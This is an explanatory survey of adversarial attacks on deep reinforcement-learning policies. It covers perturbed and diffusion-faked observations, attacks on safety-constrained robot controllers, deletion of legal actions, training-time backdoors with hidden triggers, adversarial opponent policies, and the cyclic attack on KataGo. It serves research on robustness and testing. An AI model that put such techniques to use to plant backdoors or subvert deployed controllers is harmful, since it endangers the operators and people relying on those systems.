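A second experiment shows that a policy can be vulnerable to attack even when a weak network is not the cause. Zhang, Chen and colleagues calculated the best policy for a small grid world exactly, without a neural network. The agent had to reach a target while avoiding traps, and the attacker could report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. The agent reached the target when there was no attack, but kept walking into a trap under attack. Its actions were correct for the false positions it observed, so a better network would not have helped.

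Learning an attack is much harder when the victim sees images, because the attacker must choose 28,224 numbers at every step. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) split the attack between a learned "director", which picks the action the victim should be pushed towards, and an "actor", which uses the victim's gradients to find a change within the budget that pushes it towards that action. In Pong, the director then chooses from only a handful of actions, but the attacker needs full access to the victim's network to compute the gradients.

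The table compares this attack with random noise, an attack that minimises the probability of the best action on each frame separately, and the undivided learned attack from Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The attacked policies were trained with DQN for the Atari games and PPO for the robots. The budgets for the games and the robots are on different scales.

| Task | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | Each frame separately | Undivided learned attack | Director and actor |
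|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | – | −872 | −2,580 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | – | −660 | −356 |

In Pong, adversarial changes of at most a twentieth of one brightness level took the policy from winning every point to losing every point. Random noise of that size had no effect. The attack that treats frames separately also did serious damage, so planning ahead accounts for only part of the loss.

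The undivided learned attack barely worked on the games, because it did not learn an effective strategy in the same number of training steps as the divided one. On HalfCheetah, where the policy observes only 17 numbers, it did slightly better than the divided attack. A weak result from a learned attack may therefore mean only that the attacker needed more training.

An attack can also do more damage with the same budget by concentrating it on certain inputs. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared two attacks on a simulated four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. When they spread the changes evenly over all the robot's readings, the robot wandered slightly but still reached the goal. When they used the same budget mainly on readings from the front, it ran into hazards and never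 reached the goal. They then built an attack that learns which inputs to concentrate on.

### Images that show a different situation

An attack that can change each pixel only slightly leaves the scene in an image intact. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in the driving simulator AirSim. Even when the attack can change each pixel by up to 15 brightness levels, the pedestrians remain visible in the noisy frame. A defence that removes the noise can recover the scene.

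Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the frame with a realistic picture of a different situation. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by gradually removing noise from a random image. The model learns from ordinary play to predict the next frame from the frames and actions before it. During the attack, the victim's estimates of returns guide the model towards frames that will make the victim choose a poor action. Another network, trained to recognise normal frames, keeps the result realistic.

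SHIFT has two versions. The first generates each frame from what really happened, and might remove the pedestrians from an otherwise accurate view. The second makes each frame follow from the false ones before it, and might show the car already past the crossing. The table gives the average returns of undefended DQN policies over ten runs, when SHIFT attacked every step or only the quarter of steps it rated most important.

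| Environment | No attack | Altered view, every step | Altered view, quarter of steps | False story, every step | False story, quarter of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | 55.0 | −318.0 | −326.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

In Doom, altering the view on a quarter of the steps removed only about a quarter of the return, so Lin and colleagues' result for timed attacks does not hold for every game and attack. The attack in the last column alters more frames than it appears to. On the steps where it is not trying to cause a bad action, it still shows the victim false frames, so the victim never sees a true one.

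The advantage of changing the scene is clearest against a policy that cleans its input with its own diffusion model. In Freeway, attacks that changed each pixel by up to 15 levels left that policy with at least 28.5 points, while the two versions of SHIFT reduced it to 21.8 and 10.6. Sun, Liu and colleagues say that SHIFT reduces scores by more than 50 per cent across environments. But in Freeway, two of the five defended policies kept more than half of the undefended policy's normal score under every version of the attack.

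Some of these failures are not evidence of poor perception. A human driver who saw only a convincing video of an empty crossing would also keep going. When SHIFT disguises a state as one that calls for a different action, even a policy that chooses perfectly for the scene it sees will make mistakes. The policy would need a reason to distrust its input, such as a jump between frames or a conflicting reading from a second sensor. The altered view can create such jumps when an object suddenly disappears. The false story avoids them, but a single true frame could reveal the deception.

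SHIFT's attacker also has the victim's policy, knows the defences and sees the true state at every step. But the diffusion model does not depend on the victim, so an attacker can reuse it against other policies in the same environment.

### Attacks built from recordings

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows much less. The targets are controllers trained to earn reward while obeying safety limits, such as a maximum speed. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of each controller behaving safely, but never sees the controller's weights or sends it test inputs. The attacker can also practise in an environment for the same task and receive the task's reward.

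The attacker uses the recordings and its own practice to train three models: one that scores how much a state differs from those in the safe recordings, a substitute policy, and one that predicts the next observation. At each step, the attacker looks for a small change to the observation that would lead the substitute into a state with a high score, then passes the changed observation to the real controller. The attack depends on transfer, as do the substitute-based attacks of Huang and colleagues, but here the attacker aims to break the safety limits rather than lower the return.

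Fan and colleagues tested the attack in five simulated tasks. In CarRun, a car must stay within a corridor and a speed limit. With the largest budget, the average number of steps in which the car broke these limits rose from 0.1 to 256.6 out of 300. In DroneRun, the average number of violations rose from 0 to 256.1. The attack did more damage than random changes of the same size in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget.

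An operator who monitored only the return could miss the attack. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the average number of speeding steps rose from 0.01 to 11.9, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. In DroneRun, the return even rose along with the number of violations as the budget increased.

Fan and colleagues also attacked controllers using recordings of other, separately trained controllers. Across 11 such pairings, the median damage was 1.03 times that of an attack based on recordings of the victim itself. Keeping a controller's recordings private therefore does not protect it if somebody has published recordings of a similar one.

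They also tried the attack on a small real robot that drove around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, compared with none of 20 without an attack and none of 5 with random changes of the same size. Few attacks in this literature have been tested physically. The robot compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, and the researchers altered those numbers along with its measured speed and rate of turning. They did not put anything in front of the camera.

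### Removing available actions

Many game-playing policies also receive a list of legal actions. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied an attacker who deletes entries from that list before the policy chooses. The attacker must leave at least one action, and the policy receives no signal that any are missing.

The simplest test is Kuhn poker, which has three cards and two actions. A player facing a bet should fold with the jack, the lowest card, and call with the king, the highest. The learned attacker removed the option to fold with the jack or call with the king, which forced the worse choice in both cases.

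The largest test used a version of Leduc poker with 40 cards and 5,531 possible situations for the victim. A DQN agent learned by self-play, and the attacker removed actions from one of the two players. That player lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when the learned attacker removed them. The choice of situations matters more than their number. In ordinary Leduc poker, with a simpler learning algorithm, removing actions in about 65 situations cost the player 2.32 per hand when the attacker chose the situations and 1.03 when they were chosen at random.

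In these experiments, unlike the others, the victim kept learning under attack. In ordinary Leduc, the player averaged +0.05 per hand without an attack, −0.58 when the attacker removed actions only in the final test, and −2.65 when training continued under the restrictions. Of these results, the −0.58 is comparable to those from attacks on a fixed policy.

Kujur attributes part of the extra loss to self-play, because the opponent can learn to exploit a restricted player. But in Kuhn poker, the restricted player lost 0.84 per hand against an opponent that had stopped learning and 0.98 against one that kept learning, so the opponent's learning explains only a small part of that loss.

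Removing an action also did more harm than replacing it after the policy had chosen. In Kuhn poker, attackers with equal training reduced the result to −1.01 by removing actions and to −0.24 by replacing them. In a small chase game on a grid, the learned attacker lowered the prey's average reward from 0.70 to −0.58 by removing actions. Permanently removing the option to move up left the reward at 0.71, because the prey took another route. All these games are small, with at most five actions, and larger games may offer more ways around a missing action.

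### Whether real attackers have this access

Most of these attacks require changing a policy's input while it is running, and few real attackers can edit a sensor feed. An attacker with enough access to a robot's software to rewrite its camera images may also be able to send commands directly to its motors, in which case altering the images would add little except concealment.

The later designs address the part of this objection about the attacker's knowledge. Huang and colleagues needed only a substitute policy for their transferred attacks, and Fan and colleagues needed only recordings and a suitable practice environment. Both designs still require the attacker to change the input, and Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker has already compromised the software between the camera and the controller.

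Changing the physical scene would avoid that requirement. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might confuse a car's steering policy. They base this on physical attacks against image classifiers and did not test it on a policy. An attack on a real scene must work from different angles and in different lighting, and it cannot rely on changes too small for a camera to record. Their figure for ε = 0.001 is therefore weak evidence of what paint could do.

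Another reply is that attacks are useful as tests even if nobody carries them out. Sun, Zheng and colleagues present theirs partly as a way to measure a policy's worst-case performance before deployment. This use is reasonable for systems that may face an attacker, but the results do not predict how often ordinary sensor errors will cause failure. In their Pong test, random noise with the same budget as the attack did no harm.

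Missing actions are easier to imagine in practice because, as Kujur points out, a motor can break, a rule can change or a software service can withdraw a function. Random removal is a better guide to the effects of such events than targeted removal, since they are not aimed at the policy's most important decisions. Targeted removal requires control of the platform the policy runs on.

### Tampering during training

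An attacker with access to training can plant a backdoor, so that the policy behaves normally until a trigger appears in its observations. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways an attacker might get that access. A company may outsource training to the attacker, or it may train the policy itself in an environment the attacker has tampered with. In the second case, the attacker can change the observations and rewards during training but not the policy's actions.

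The backdoor works through the normal learning process. The algorithm in the experiments makes an action more likely if it brings more reward than the average action in the same state. The attacker adds the trigger to a small number of training frames and changes the rewards that follow, so that the attacker's chosen action earns the highest normal reward and all others earn the lowest. The policy learns that this action is the right response to the trigger, just as it learns to move its paddle towards the ball. The low rewards for other actions matter because the policy would not learn to prefer one action if every action after the trigger earned a high reward.

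Kiourti and colleagues tested backdoors in six Atari games, using a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen as the trigger. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025 per cent, was enough to plant a backdoor that made the policy take an action chosen by the attacker. The backdoored policies played badly when the patch was present and otherwise played as well as normally trained ones. The patch did not affect normally trained policies, so the damage came from the altered training.

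Backdoor attacks largely avoid having to calculate a change for every frame, but somebody must still make the trigger appear. *TrojDRL* does so by altering the observation on its way to the policy. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) describes backdoors with triggers that the environment itself produces. The behavior of other agents might produce such a trigger, in which case nobody has to intercept the observations after training.

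A backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary tests because they rarely contain the trigger. *SleeperNets* (2024) measures this with the benign return ratio, a poisoned policy's return without the trigger as a percentage of an unpoisoned policy's return. In Highway Merge, a simulated driving task, the ratio was between 98.6 and 99.7 per cent in all six settings. Kiourti and colleagues tried existing methods for finding backdoors in image classifiers, but these did not work on their policies. The methods assume that the network sorts inputs into classes, each with a correct label, whereas an RL policy may have several good actions in the same state.

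## Attacks by another player in the same environment

Anyone who shares an environment with a policy can affect what it observes, even without direct access to its inputs. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car, and a trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data, but neither can set these observations to arbitrary values. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether this limited influence is enough to defeat a trained policy.

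Gleave and colleagues study an attacker that controls the opponent's body in a two-player game but cannot directly modify the victim's inputs or see its weights. The victim's policy stays fixed, so the attacker faces an ordinary RL problem. They consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

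### Four games between simulated robots

The victims were policies that a team at OpenAI had trained and published. They had learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each player observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. There are four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line. The humanoid blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
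- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between two humanoids. The goalkeeper wins if the kicker fails to score, as long as the goalkeeper stays near the goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other has fallen wins.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the players have four-legged bodies.

The attackers started with random weights and trained with PPO for 20 million steps, between 1.5 and 3 per cent of the victims' training. They received a reward only at the end of each game. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

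In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal opponent. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner fell over without any contact. In Kick and Defend, the attacking goalkeeper wriggled on the ground and did not try to block the ball, yet the kicker often failed to kick it.

The 86 per cent figure comes from 1,000 games, so chance has little effect on it, but it covers only the best of five attackers against one victim, the single runner in the published set. A separate re-implementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, produced an attacker that won 71 per cent of its games, also by falling down and moving seemingly at random.

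The rules of both games help the attacker, because the blocker and the goalkeeper win by default if the victim breaks down. A kicker acting as the attacker would have to disable the goalkeeper and then score. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Adam Gleave said that early experiments had worked better with the goalkeeper as the attacker, and that he expected the reverse to be harder.

### The blindfold test

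To test whether the attacker won simply by lying in the runner's path, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner. They replaced that part of the runner's observation with fixed values typical of the start of a game, and left the runner's weights and the attacker unchanged.

| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
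| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

The blindfolded runner beat the attacker in 99 per cent of games, so the attacker's body did little to block it. The two versions of the runner differ only in whether they observe the opponent's position, so the attacker must win by influencing what the runner observes. The test doesn't show which features of the attacker's posture matter, or why the network responds to them so badly.

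An ideal decision-maker never does worse on average by having more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Using its opponent's position helps the runner against normal blockers, but it also gives the attacker a way to control the runner.

The table also shows that the attacker is the better blocker against a runner that can see, but the normal opponent is far better against one that cannot. This lack of a single ranking is a problem for self-play, which usually relies on the assumption that a policy that beats the current opponent has improved in general.

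### Strange opponents that are not attackers

Behaving unlike the opponents in training was not enough to defeat these victims. Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that took random actions and another that exerted no force, and each won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. The attacker's training had therefore found a particular kind of unfamiliar behaviour that could defeat the victims.

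The evidence from Kick and Defend is weaker, because even the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30 to 50 per cent of games. Some of the attacker's wins may therefore be due to poor kicking or to the kicker's unfamiliarity with a goalkeeper on the ground.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations in each victim's network, the numbers its inner layers produce, while the victim played a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to calculate how likely the activations were when the victim played other opponents. The activations were least likely against the attacker and only slightly more likely against the random opponent. Against other normal opponents they looked ordinary, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as against the random opponent.

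The attacker causes unusual activations in the victim's network, but these cannot fully explain the attacker's success. The random opponent caused activations almost as unusual and still lost nearly every game of You Shall Not Pass.

Gleave told Filan that his best guess, which nobody had tested, was that self-play teaches a policy to rely on cues that an opponent can exaggerate. For example, a kicker may learn to adjust its step according to which way the goalkeeper is facing. If the goalkeeper twists its limbs far beyond the normal range, the kicker may adjust so much that it loses its balance.

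### Sumo and the number of inputs

The attack worked less well in Sumo Humans, where an attacker that falls over loses immediately. The attackers learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker. Against the other two victims, the attackers won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normal opponents won.

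Gleave and colleagues also changed the rules of Sumo. In the original game, a player that fell before its opponent touched it got a draw, but in their version it lost. The victims had trained under the more lenient original rule.

The attackers did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they expected a victim to be easier to attack if its opponent controlled more of its inputs. The opponent's joint positions make up 15 of the victim's inputs in Sumo Ants and 24 in Sumo Humans. But, as Gleave acknowledged to Filan, an ant is also much harder to topple because it has four legs and a low centre of mass. The comparison therefore cannot show how much each difference contributed to the result.

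Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested attacks in Simple Push, a game in which the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target and the aggressor has to work it out. The usual attack method failed. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send the other a token at every step. The tokens had no effect on movement or rewards, so the best policy would ignore them. Attacks failed when players could choose from fewer than 25 tokens and succeeded when they could choose from 50 or more.

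This experiment kept the physics the same, so it supports the theory better than the comparison of ants and humanoids does. It is still not conclusive, because training also became less stable as the number of tokens grew, and the victims may not have learned to play as well.

The attack was also much stronger when the attacker played the defender. With 50 tokens, it earned almost twice the return of a normal defender, while an attacker playing the aggressor needed about 20 million steps just to match a normal aggressor. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this is because the aggressor has to watch the defender to find the target, which lets the defender mislead it.

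### Why self-play missed the weakness

Self-play can leave such weaknesses in place, even though it is a kind of training against an adversary. Gleave and colleagues point out that it can settle into a *local equilibrium*, in which neither player can improve by changing its policy slightly, although a very different policy might win easily. Gleave told Filan about an experiment that supports this. The team trained one of the victim's normal opponents further with the attack method, but the opponent did not improve. The successful attackers had started from random weights, far from anything the victim had practised against.

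The obvious remedy is to train the victim against the attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this in the game You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's share of wins fell to around 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against normal opponents. Another runner, trained against both, kept most of its skill, although the normal opponent now won 57 per cent of games.

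Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. Unlike the first attacker, they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The retraining had apparently taught the runners not to fall over at the sight of a contorted opponent, so the new attackers had to make physical contact.

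The first attackers would also be easy to notice because they behaved unusually, such as a goalkeeper writhing on the ground. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) describes a method that limits how far the attacker moves the game away from its normal states. The method also covers attackers with only partial control of the opponent. In Robosumo, another simulated wrestling game, it produced much less conspicuous attacks with the same win rate.

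### Attackers that read the victim's internal state

Gleave and colleagues' attackers learned only from playing against the victim. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) gave attackers access to the victim's network while it played. They used Google Research Football, a simulated football game, with each policy controlling a team of 11. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, half against a simple programmed opponent and half against another trained policy.

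Casper and colleagues compared a black-box attacker with three white-box attackers. The first white-box attacker received the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of its own future return, the second received activations from the victim's last hidden layer, and the third received all of this. The action probabilities show what the victim is likely to do next. An attacker can reverse the sign of the return estimate to judge its own position, because one side's gain is roughly the other's loss.

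All three white-box attackers learned faster than the black-box attacker and finished with better results. The two that received activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker after 50 million. With 20 victims, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 for the first attacker and 0.00002 or less for the other two).

Part of this advantage may not reflect any flaw in the victims, because knowing the odds of each of an opponent's next moves helps even against a good player. The faster learning is still useful for testing. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods favour defenders, because developers always have access to their own networks and attackers usually don't.

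### Searching for weak starting positions

Researchers can also find weaknesses without training an opponent, by searching for situations in which the victim plays badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applied a method of this kind, called MADRID, to TiZero. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computer system and was the strongest policy at the time for the full 11-a-side version of Google Research Football.

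MADRID searches over the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. It needs a way to distinguish positions that TiZero plays badly from positions that are simply hopeless, so it compares TiZero with weaker policies from the same position. For each starting position, it estimates

regret = V(weaker policy against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero),

where V is 1 if the first side scores, −1 if the second side scores and 0 if neither does within 128 steps. A full match lasts 3,000 steps. A positive result means that the weaker policy did better than TiZero would have done in its place.

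The weaker policies were 48 versions of TiZero from earlier in its training and three programmed bots. The program divides the pitch into 160 cells and stores the worst position it has found for each combination of cell and weaker policy. It repeatedly takes a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and plays four games of each kind. If the new position has a higher estimated regret than the one stored for its cell and weaker policy, the program replaces the stored position with the new one.

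TiZero did slightly better on average than the weaker policies from random starting positions. But from the positions MADRID found, a weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90 per cent of cases and scored against it in about 70 per cent. These positions covered the whole pitch. In some of them, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside or shot into its own goal. It also had trouble stopping an opponent who ran slowly with the ball, because its defenders tried to block the opponent rather than take the ball.

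The search selected positions where TiZero does badly, some of which a match might never reach, so these percentages do not measure how often it fails in an ordinary match. The percentages are probably also somewhat too high, because shots in the simulator involve chance, and a search that keeps the worst of many four-game averages will keep some positions where TiZero was merely unlucky. The individual mistakes are still informative, since a policy that understood offside would not make such passes from any position. An opponent could also exploit the weakness against slow runners without choosing where the players start.

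### Neutral third parties

An attacker may not have to compete with the victim. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* had extended the attack to StarCraft II, a complex strategy video game, with the attacker as one of the two players. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead added units that belong to neither side of a StarCraft II battle. They also added cars to a driving simulator in which the victims were other cars.

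An outsider may not know what the victims get rewarded for, so Peng and colleagues rewarded the attackers when the victims failed in ways such as suffering damage or taking too long. Because an outsider may also see only part of the battlefield, the researchers trained a network with memory to estimate, from what the attackers could see, how much each step contributed to the victims' eventual failure. The table gives the percentage of tasks the victims completed successfully.

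| Task | Without attackers | With attackers |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one soldier against one | 100 | 4 |
| StarCraft II, one large walker against 30 small creatures | 100 | 10 |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers against eight | 95 | 8 |
| StarCraft II, mixed teams of ten | 96 | 0 |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100 | 12 |
| Road junction, one victim car | 72 | 28 |

The losses are large, but their cause is less clear than in You Shall Not Pass. Neutral units could confuse the victims' networks or simply get in the way. A blindfold test would help separate these explanations. The mere presence of extra units is probably not enough to cause such large losses, because on several tasks neutral units trained with an older kind of reward did much less damage.

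The driving results need particular caution because even the best possible driver depends on the cooperation of others, and three cars acting together could probably make a competent human crash. Gleave and colleagues avoided driving for this reason. Czempin and Gleave describe earlier work by Sampo Kuutti and others that addressed the problem by counting only collisions the victim could have prevented. The victims, which had learned to drive by imitation, were still vulnerable.

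Peng and colleagues also retrained one group of StarCraft II victims against the attackers. Its success rate rose from 0 to 80 per cent under attack but fell from 95 to 35 per cent without attackers. Something similar happened to the runner that trained only against its attacker.

### Whether the victims were simply weak players

Most of these victims were not very good by human standards. Gleave told Filan that the simulated kickers were "not about to win the World Cup". *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) raises the possibility that the humanoids were vulnerable because of their limited ability, in which case stronger training might solve the problem. Their bodies also made them fragile. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that an attacker in such games can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions, and a two-legged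 robot may fall over after a slightly wrong movement.

The controls answer part of this objection. The runner was not generally incompetent, since it beat random and motionless opponents more than 99 per cent of the time and, when blindfolded, beat the attacker almost every time. According to Gleave, the original developers had also pushed one of the victims with random forces, and it coped well. TiZero was the best policy available for its game, but that doesn't establish that it played football as well as a person.

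None of these experiments can show whether much stronger players have similar weaknesses. In his interview, Gleave said he expected similar weaknesses in strong players that act directly on a network's output, but thought players that look ahead with tree search would be much harder to fool. To test a stronger player, Wang and colleagues chose KataGo, a Go program that uses tree search and plays far better than any human.

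## The attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The attacker plays so badly that beginners can beat it, but it wins because KataGo misjudges positions in which KataGo's own stones form a ring. KataGo's developer and a later research team tried to remove this weakness by further training. This stopped most of the attacks it was designed to stop, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended version tested.

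### Capture, liberties and living groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a paper on Go programs that use language models, sets out the rules of capture. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

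A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with best play, and dead if its owner cannot save it. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot fill both in one move. Good players often leave a dead group on the board, because capturing it would waste moves.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in succession. In games between people, the players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used computer rules that skip this step. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection in areas that touch only their stones. A dead stone can therefore stop the opponent from scoring the empty area around it, unless the area would be safe even if the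 opponent passed on every turn. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second, so there are no ties.

### How KataGo combines a network with search

KataGo's network takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. When KataGo chooses moves from the policy output alone, it plays about as well as a weak professional.

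With search, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each visit starts from the current position and steps through the tree. On its own turns, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions already examined after *c*, and p(c) is the probability of *c* in the policy output. N is the number of positions examined beyond the current one, n(c) is the number of those that follow *c*, and α is a constant. The second term directs the search to moves that have a high policy probability but that it has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same rule from the opponent's side. When a visit reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path. After the last visit, KataGo tends to play the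 move with the most visits.

KataGo trains its network by self-play. The policy output learns to match the results of the search, and the value output learns to predict the winner. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked is superhuman above 128 visits per move. But the search still depends on the network, so if the network overrates a position and gives the opponent's best reply a low probability, the search may take a very long time to find the mistake.

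### Why Go looked like a hard target

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. An attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, so it has far less freedom than one that can put a simulated body into any posture. KataGo also looks ahead before each move, unlike the simulated wrestlers and footballers.

Self-play was another reason for optimism, because idealised versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Ordinary self-play can fail in games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But Wojciech Czarnecki and others had argued that in real games like Go, such cycles become rarer as players become more skilled.

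Go also has no inherent conflict between playing well and resisting attack, because perfect play achieves both. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the weaknesses they found.

### Training against a frozen victim

The attacker's network is much smaller than KataGo's and starts with random weights. It plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker can query KataGo's network but has no access to its weights.

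The attacker also searches before each move, usually with 600 visits. In ordinary self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. Because the attacker faces a different program, its search instead samples KataGo's replies from the policy output of KataGo's network. This models KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, and approximates it with little compute when KataGo searches. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's whole search for each reply, which multiplies the compute by KataGo's number of visits.

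An attacker with random weights would lose nearly every game to KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions from KataGo's published training history. They moved the attacker to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. For their strongest attacker, they then raised KataGo's visits in stages to 131,072. The attacker could learn even from games it lost, because its network also had to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board.

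### The passing trick

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones in the areas KataGo surrounded. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. The attacker scored its corner, and its scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring much of the rest of the board.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost them all. It won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last stone, its network predicted a win by an average of 135 points, but it went on to lose by an average of 86.

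Under human rules the scattered stones are dead and KataGo has won, so a person might also have passed. But Wang and colleagues say that KataGo received the computer rules as part of its input and had trained on them at least as often as on any other set. They had also switched off its options for more human-like play. KataGo therefore lost the game it was set up to play. Its error concerned when to end the game, though, so it is weak evidence of any deeper misunderstanding of Go.

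A little search also weakened the attack. At 8 visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15 per cent with the less accurate model of KataGo's search and 88 per cent with the more accurate one. At 32 visits, the attack no longer worked.

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside its own safe territory. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the change introduced a new weakness, because in some positions the player who moves first loses stones, so passing is best. Another attacker learned to set up such positions.

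### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the modified KataGo, they obtained an attacker that no longer depended on passing. In a typical game they describe, KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. Around move 20, the attacker placed a small group that a strong player would consider dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded it, and its surrounding stones eventually joined into a ring.

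From move 74, the attacker slowly built a wall around the outside of the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, which decided the game. In such games, KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture.

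The same attacker also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing, as the table shows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be between about 58 and 84 per cent. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so that much search is impractical in ordinary use.

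More search does help KataGo choose better moves. Kellin Pelrine, an expert on the team, examined ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen the wrong move in all ten positions. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight. But KataGo lost these games to an earlier attacker that had trained only against KataGo with 256 visits or fewer.

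The final attacker's traps took more moves to complete. In a sample of 25 games per attacker, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for the earlier attacker. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits. Given a billion visits per position, it still chose a losing move in all five.

### How a beginner's program beats a superhuman one

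A Go novice on the team played two games against the cyclic attacker and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The attacker's search still modelled its human opponents as KataGo, so it predicted their moves badly. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because attackers trained against one version of KataGo often did poorly even against other versions.

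KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues looked for this circular pattern because it distinguishes attacking a particular weakness from training a better Go player. They also recorded how much computation went into training the attacker, since someone with enough computers could beat KataGo by training a stronger program.

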